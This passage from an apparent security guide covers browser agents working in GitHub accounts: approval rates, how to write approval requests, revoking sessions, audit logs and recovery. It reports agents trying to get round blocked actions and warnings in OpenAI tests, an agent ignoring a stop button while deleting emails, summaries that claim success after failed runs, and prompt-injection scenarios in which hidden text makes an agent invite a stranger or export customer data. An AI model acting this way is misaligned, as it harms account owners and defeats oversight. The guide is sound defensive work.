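| 100% | 1 in 200 tasks | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 36 | 5.5 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 1 in 23 | 8.8 |
| 5%, as late in a long session | 1 in 21 | 9.6 |
| No confirmations | 1 in 20 | 10 |

A user who approves half of the bad requests therefore has more than five times as many serious errors as one who refuses them all. At the refusal rate in Anthropic's study, confirmations remove only about an eighth of the risk.

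The last rows are probably too pessimistic for everyday tasks. Someone who asked for a vegetarian pizza may well notice that the agent is about to order pepperoni, whereas reading a shell command takes expertise. But OpenAI's 90% looks optimistic. If Operator asked for approval in 92% of the relevant cases, users would have to refuse about 98% of the bad requests to achieve a 90% reduction. The original 5% is also uncertain. If the true rate is between 2% and 11%, the best case would be between 1 in 500 and about 1 in 90.

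If a user approves half of the bad requests, having the agent ask before every serious error would lower the remaining risk only from 2.75% to 2.5%. If the agent stayed the same but the user refused three-quarters of the bad requests, the risk would fall to about 1.6%. Once an agent asks most of the time, improving how people answer is more useful than making the agent ask more often.

### Fewer requests, better placed

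One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often, and only about decisions where the user knows something the agent doesn't. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session supports this, since the testers did worst after many requests. But even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often isn't enough by itself.

How carefully users review a request also seems to depend on what the agent asks them to approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another method, so the 39% doesn't measure how often rejections prevented harm, but it shows that people engage with plans instead of approving them automatically.

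Google's auto browse shows the user a plan before it starts. Claude in Chrome's classic side panel did the same in its manual mode, but the newer Cowork panel may ask a question or two and then starts without showing a plan. It therefore no longer asks users to approve a plan, the kind of request that Claude Code users examined most closely.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm. The comparison also relies on another model's grading of the sessions.

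Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all the code he writes. But when Claude reviews another team's pull request for him, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review himself.

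For the GitHub job, the developer could let the agent apply labels without asking. Before closing any issues, the agent would list the forty it considers duplicates, each with a link to the original, so that the developer could review them together and approve them once. A careless approval would close all forty, but the team can reopen them. Any change to collaborators or to the repository's visibility should have its own request, even if the developer has already approved a plan.

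### A good request and a poor one

Suppose that the agent is working in an administrator's session and has reached the part of the job where it matches the repository's settings to those of the team's other projects. One of those projects is public, so it is about to make this repository public too. A poor request might read:

> I've matched the settings to your other projects. Should I save the changes?

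The developer asked for matching settings and will probably say yes. Nothing in the request shows that private code is about to become public. A good request would read:

> Should I make northfield/billing-api, which is currently private, public? Anyone on the internet could then read and copy all its code and history, and making it private again would not remove their copies. You did not mention visibility in your instructions. I am suggesting this because northfield/website is public.

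This names the repository, the exact change and its consequence, and separates what the developer asked for from what the agent inferred. The buttons should name the outcomes, "Keep private" and "Make public", because someone clicking quickly could press "Yes" without reading the question.

Operator's own approval requests fell between these two. In an example OpenAI published, the user had asked Operator to delete all emails labeled "GitHub Notifications". Operator named the label and said it was about to delete the emails, but did not say how many there were or whether the user could get them back.

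A well-written approval request can still be wrong, because the model may have misread the page or followed hostile text. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic check so that they can't influence the check to allow a bad action, but a person reading a request sees that kind of explanation. It would be safer for the program around the model to fill in the repository's name and the proposed change from the action itself. If a product doesn't do this, the developer should look at the live page before approving anything serious.

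An agent that is refused permission for an action may look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested what its models did just after Auto-review had blocked an action and told them not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, and most of the obstacles were low-stakes. A developer who refuses an agent's request to make a repository public should still watch the agent's next few steps, or stop the task and finish changing the settings by hand.

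## Checking, stopping and undoing the agent's changes

A sign-in in OpenAI's cloud browser outlasts the task, so after every run the developer should end the agent's access as well as check its work:

1. Compare the issues the agent closed or relabelled with the list the developer approved.
2. Compare the repository's collaborators, visibility, branch rules and webhooks with notes made before the run.
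3. Look in the account's own settings for new SSH keys, access tokens and authorised apps.
4. Save the agent's list of steps.
5. Clear GitHub's data from the agent's browser, and withdraw any standing permission to use the site.
6. Cancel any scheduled task that would open the account again.

After a run with a triage account, the developer can skip the comparison of settings.

### When a run has gone wrong

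If the agent has done something harmful, the developer needs a shorter list:

1. Stop the agent.
2. End its session.
3. Remove anyone it let in, and revoke every key and token it could have seen or made.
4. Save the records, and compare them with the current state of the account.
5. Restore what the agent deleted or changed.
6. Tell the people affected.

Stopping the agent, ending the session and revoking access come first because they prevent further harm and don't require the developer to know exactly what happened. The session has to end before the developer revokes tokens, or the agent could create a new token while the developer is deleting the old ones. If the developer restores a branch while the agent or an unwanted collaborator still has access, either could delete it again.

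The developer should save the records before repairing anything, because GitHub logs the repairs under the same account as the agent's changes. The developer should also tell an owner of the organisation at once, since only owners can open its audit log. Telling most of the people affected can wait until the developer has some facts to give them.

### Ending the agent's access

The stop button ends the agent's loop but leaves the login cookie in its browser. Closing the laptop doesn't stop a task running in a cloud browser. A stopped agent may also start again. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, companies can let activity on a GitHub pull request trigger a task, though this is off by default.

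Four measures can end a sign-in, and each leaves something behind.

| Measure | What it ends | What it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing out of GitHub in the agent's browser | The session in that browser | Other sessions, SSH keys and tokens |
| Clearing GitHub's data in the agent's browser | That browser's copy of the cookie | Other copies of the cookie, SSH keys and tokens |
| Revoking the session in GitHub's settings | The session, wherever copies of the cookie are | Other sessions, SSH keys and tokens |
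| Changing the password | New sign-ins with the old password | SSH keys, tokens and possibly open sessions |

Clearing the data is enough after a normal run, but after an incident it is safer to revoke the session at GitHub, because that also covers copied cookies. Users can make such copies themselves. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* notes that members can import cookies from another browser into the desktop app, unless an administrator prevents it. The two browsers may then share one GitHub session, and clearing the data in one leaves the other signed in.

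Revoking the session is also a way to stop an agent that ignores the stop button, as the OpenClaw agent did while deleting a Meta employee's emails. The agent may keep clicking, but GitHub will refuse its requests. If the agent was working in the developer's everyday browser profile, this signs the developer out too, which is a minor inconvenience.

ChatGPT's "Active sessions" page lets users end sessions with OpenAI's products. OpenAI says the page doesn't manage sessions with other companies' apps, so using it would leave the agent's GitHub session open.

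The developer needs to change the password only if someone could have seen it, for example because the developer pasted it into the chat. The developer has to delete tokens, SSH keys and webhooks separately, because they keep working after all four measures.

In a company that uses Codex, an administrator can also add a rule blocking github.com, which overrides any rule allowing the site and the members' own approvals. OpenAI describes these rules for its desktop app and Chrome extension, not for the cloud browser.

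### What the records contain

No single record covers everything an agent does in a GitHub account.

| Record | What it is best for | How long it lasts | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's final summary | A quick overview | As long as the conversation | It may report success after a failed run |
| The agent's steps and screenshots | What the agent opened and what was on the page | In ChatGPT agent, until the user deleted the chat | ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover |
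| OpenAI's compliance logs | What the user asked and what ChatGPT answered | 30 days | No documented entry for each click in the cloud browser |
| GitHub's audit log | Changes to members, access and settings | 180 days | It doesn't cover closing or labelling issues |
| GitHub's Git events | Cloning, pulling and pushing code | 7 days | They leave out changes made in the web browser |

The screenshots are the best evidence of what the agent saw, so the developer should keep the conversation until the incident is over. This applies even if a screenshot shows a password or key, since deleting the chat wouldn't make it safe. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could take up to 90 days to remove deleted chats and their screenshots from its systems. Its help page for the cloud browser doesn't list a retention period for screenshots.

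The compliance logs are only for companies and schools on ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu plans. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes them as append-only, meaning nobody can edit past entries. A company that wants to keep them longer than 30 days has to download them continuously.

It is less clear how much of an agent's activity these logs record. OpenAI said that for ChatGPT agent they included conversations but not individual actions, such as using the virtual computer or sending requests to apps. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (July 2026) reported much the same gap for ChatGPT Work. It describes a hypothetical attack in which hidden instructions in a support ticket make the agent export a customer list and email it to a stranger. The logs would contain the prompt and the response but neither the export nor the email. Harmonic Security therefore advises companies to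 collect logs from every connected service as well.

Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, has a newer and more encouraging list of what it can import from OpenAI. The list includes Codex's tool calls, requests to connected apps with their responses, and the tools used in each ChatGPT message. *Governance*, OpenAI's guide for companies using Codex, has a more limited list of prompts, responses and details such as the user, time and model. Neither mentions a record of each click in the cloud browser. An "app request" entry could show that ChatGPT closed an issue through the GitHub app. But if the agent closed it by clicking on the page, the company might find only a note that ChatGPT had used a browser.

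The simplest way for a company to find out is to have the agent add one label in a test repository, then check the logs for that action. The company should do this before an incident, while it can still choose another product or save more of the agent's history.

Some agents keep more detailed logs. Manus' *SIEM record format* for its agent has separate entries for each tool call and its result. All entries from one turn share an identifier, so an investigator can trace an action back to the user's message. The preview of Microsoft's Copilot Studio also keeps detailed activity logs, but only the person who made the computer-use tool can see them. Someone whose account the agent has damaged may have to ask that person for the evidence.

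### Whether GitHub's log can tell the agent from the user

If the agent and the developer use the same session, GitHub's audit log can't reliably distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* lists the details an entry can include, such as the account that acted, the account affected, the action, the repository, the time and the country. The agent's entries have the developer's username, and if both use the same computer, the entries also have the same country and network address.

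GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, appears in the log under its own name, so an owner can search for its actions or exclude them. Another company's browser agent isn't labelled this way unless the team gives it a separate account.

An agent in a remote browser has its own session, which may help the developer tell the agent's changes from their own. For example, if the developer is in Germany and the remote machine is in the United States, GitHub's log will show different countries. The network address would be more precise, but GitHub includes it only as an option. Otherwise, the developer has to match the times in GitHub's log with those in the agent's list of steps, which is much easier if the developer made no changes during the run.

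The log is also a poor record of the tidying job. GitHub's category for issues covers only deletions, so forty wrongly closed issues would not appear there. Each issue's page shows when it was closed and relabelled, and by which account.

Git events record when someone clones, pulls or pushes code with Git, the program developers use to manage versions. An owner's export of these events leaves out actions taken through the website, so it may not show that the agent deleted a branch by clicking a button. The repository's activity page is a better place to look for that deletion. According to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, the log an administrator sees on the website leaves out Git events, so an owner who relies on that log could miss them before they expire.

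### What GitHub can restore

**Deleted repositories.** An organisation owner can restore a deleted repository within the 90-day limit, although it may take up to an hour after the deletion before GitHub makes it available to restore. *How to recover a deleted GitHub repository*, by the backup vendor Rewind, warns that the restoration fails if someone has reused the name. Developers should therefore not create an empty replacement with the same name while they wait.

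If a deleted repository has forks, GitHub won't restore it until every other repository in the network has been deleted or detached, though its support staff may be able to help. Deleting the forks would be risky because one may hold the best surviving copy of the code. On servers that companies run themselves, GitHub instead detaches the restored repository from its forks, but it doesn't restore files attached to releases.

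**Deleted branches.** If the branch belonged to a closed pull request, that pull request's page normally has a button to restore it. Otherwise someone can recreate the branch from the identifier of its last commit (a saved version of the code) or from a colleague's copy. The 90-day period applies to repositories, so a deleted branch may not be recoverable for as long.

If an agent's force-push overwrites a repository's history, the replaced commits often survive on colleagues' computers, and a colleague who has them can push them back. Until then, the others should avoid updating their copies, so that nobody discards the good version by mistake.

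**Changed settings.** GitHub has no general undo button for settings. For a webhook, an exported audit log can include both the old and new lists of events that trigger it. For most other settings, the developer will need to restore the old values from notes made before the run.

Undoing the agent's changes doesn't make an exposed secret or a public comment private again. If the agent put a key in the code, deleting the file leaves the key in the repository's history and in every copy people have already made. The only remedy is to revoke the key and issue a new one.

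### An incident on November 17

Suppose that on Tuesday, November 17, 2026, a developer asks an agent in the cloud browser to tidy a private repository, northfield/billing-api, and then goes to a meeting. The developer has signed the agent in with an administrator's account.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10:12 | The agent opens an old configuration file that shows a working key for the company's payment service |
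| 10:19 | It deletes a branch that a colleague is still using, having mistaken it for an abandoned one |
| 10:24 | It follows instructions in a hostile comment and invites a stranger as a collaborator |
| 10:30 | The stranger accepts |
| 10:40 | The developer returns, sees the invitation in the agent's list of steps, stops the task and calls an owner of the organisation |
| 10:42 | From their own browser, the developer revokes the agent's GitHub session, then clears the cloud browser's GitHub data |
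| 10:44 | The developer removes the stranger and finds no new tokens, SSH keys or webhooks |
| 10:46 | The developer revokes the payment key, and payments fail until a new key is in place at 10:58 |
| 11:05 | The owner exports the audit log and Git events, and the developer saves the agent's steps and screenshots |
| 11:20 | The colleague pushes the deleted branch back from their own computer |
| 11:40 | The developer tells the rest of the team and the payment company what happened |

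Revoking the key interrupts the company's payments for 12 minutes. If the agent had only displayed the key during an otherwise normal run, the developer could reasonably have installed a new key before revoking the old one. But the agent followed a stranger's instructions after reading the key, and may have passed it on.

The investigation needs several records. The audit log lists the invitation under the developer's name, and the repository's activity page lists the branch deletion. Only the agent's own history is likely to show that it opened the configuration file, because opening a file changes nothing on GitHub.

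The stranger had access for 14 minutes. The Git events would show whether the stranger cloned the repository, but not whether they read the code on the website. The team should assume that the stranger has a copy and replace any other secrets in the code or its history. If the repository contains customers' data, the company may also have to notify those customers or a regulator.

If the team had discovered the problem later, it would have had fewer logs to check. The Git events would expire on November 24, OpenAI's compliance logs on December 17, and GitHub's audit log on May 16, 2027. After a ten-week delay, like the one with the false police tip, the team could still have found the invitation but might never have learned whether the stranger had cloned the code.
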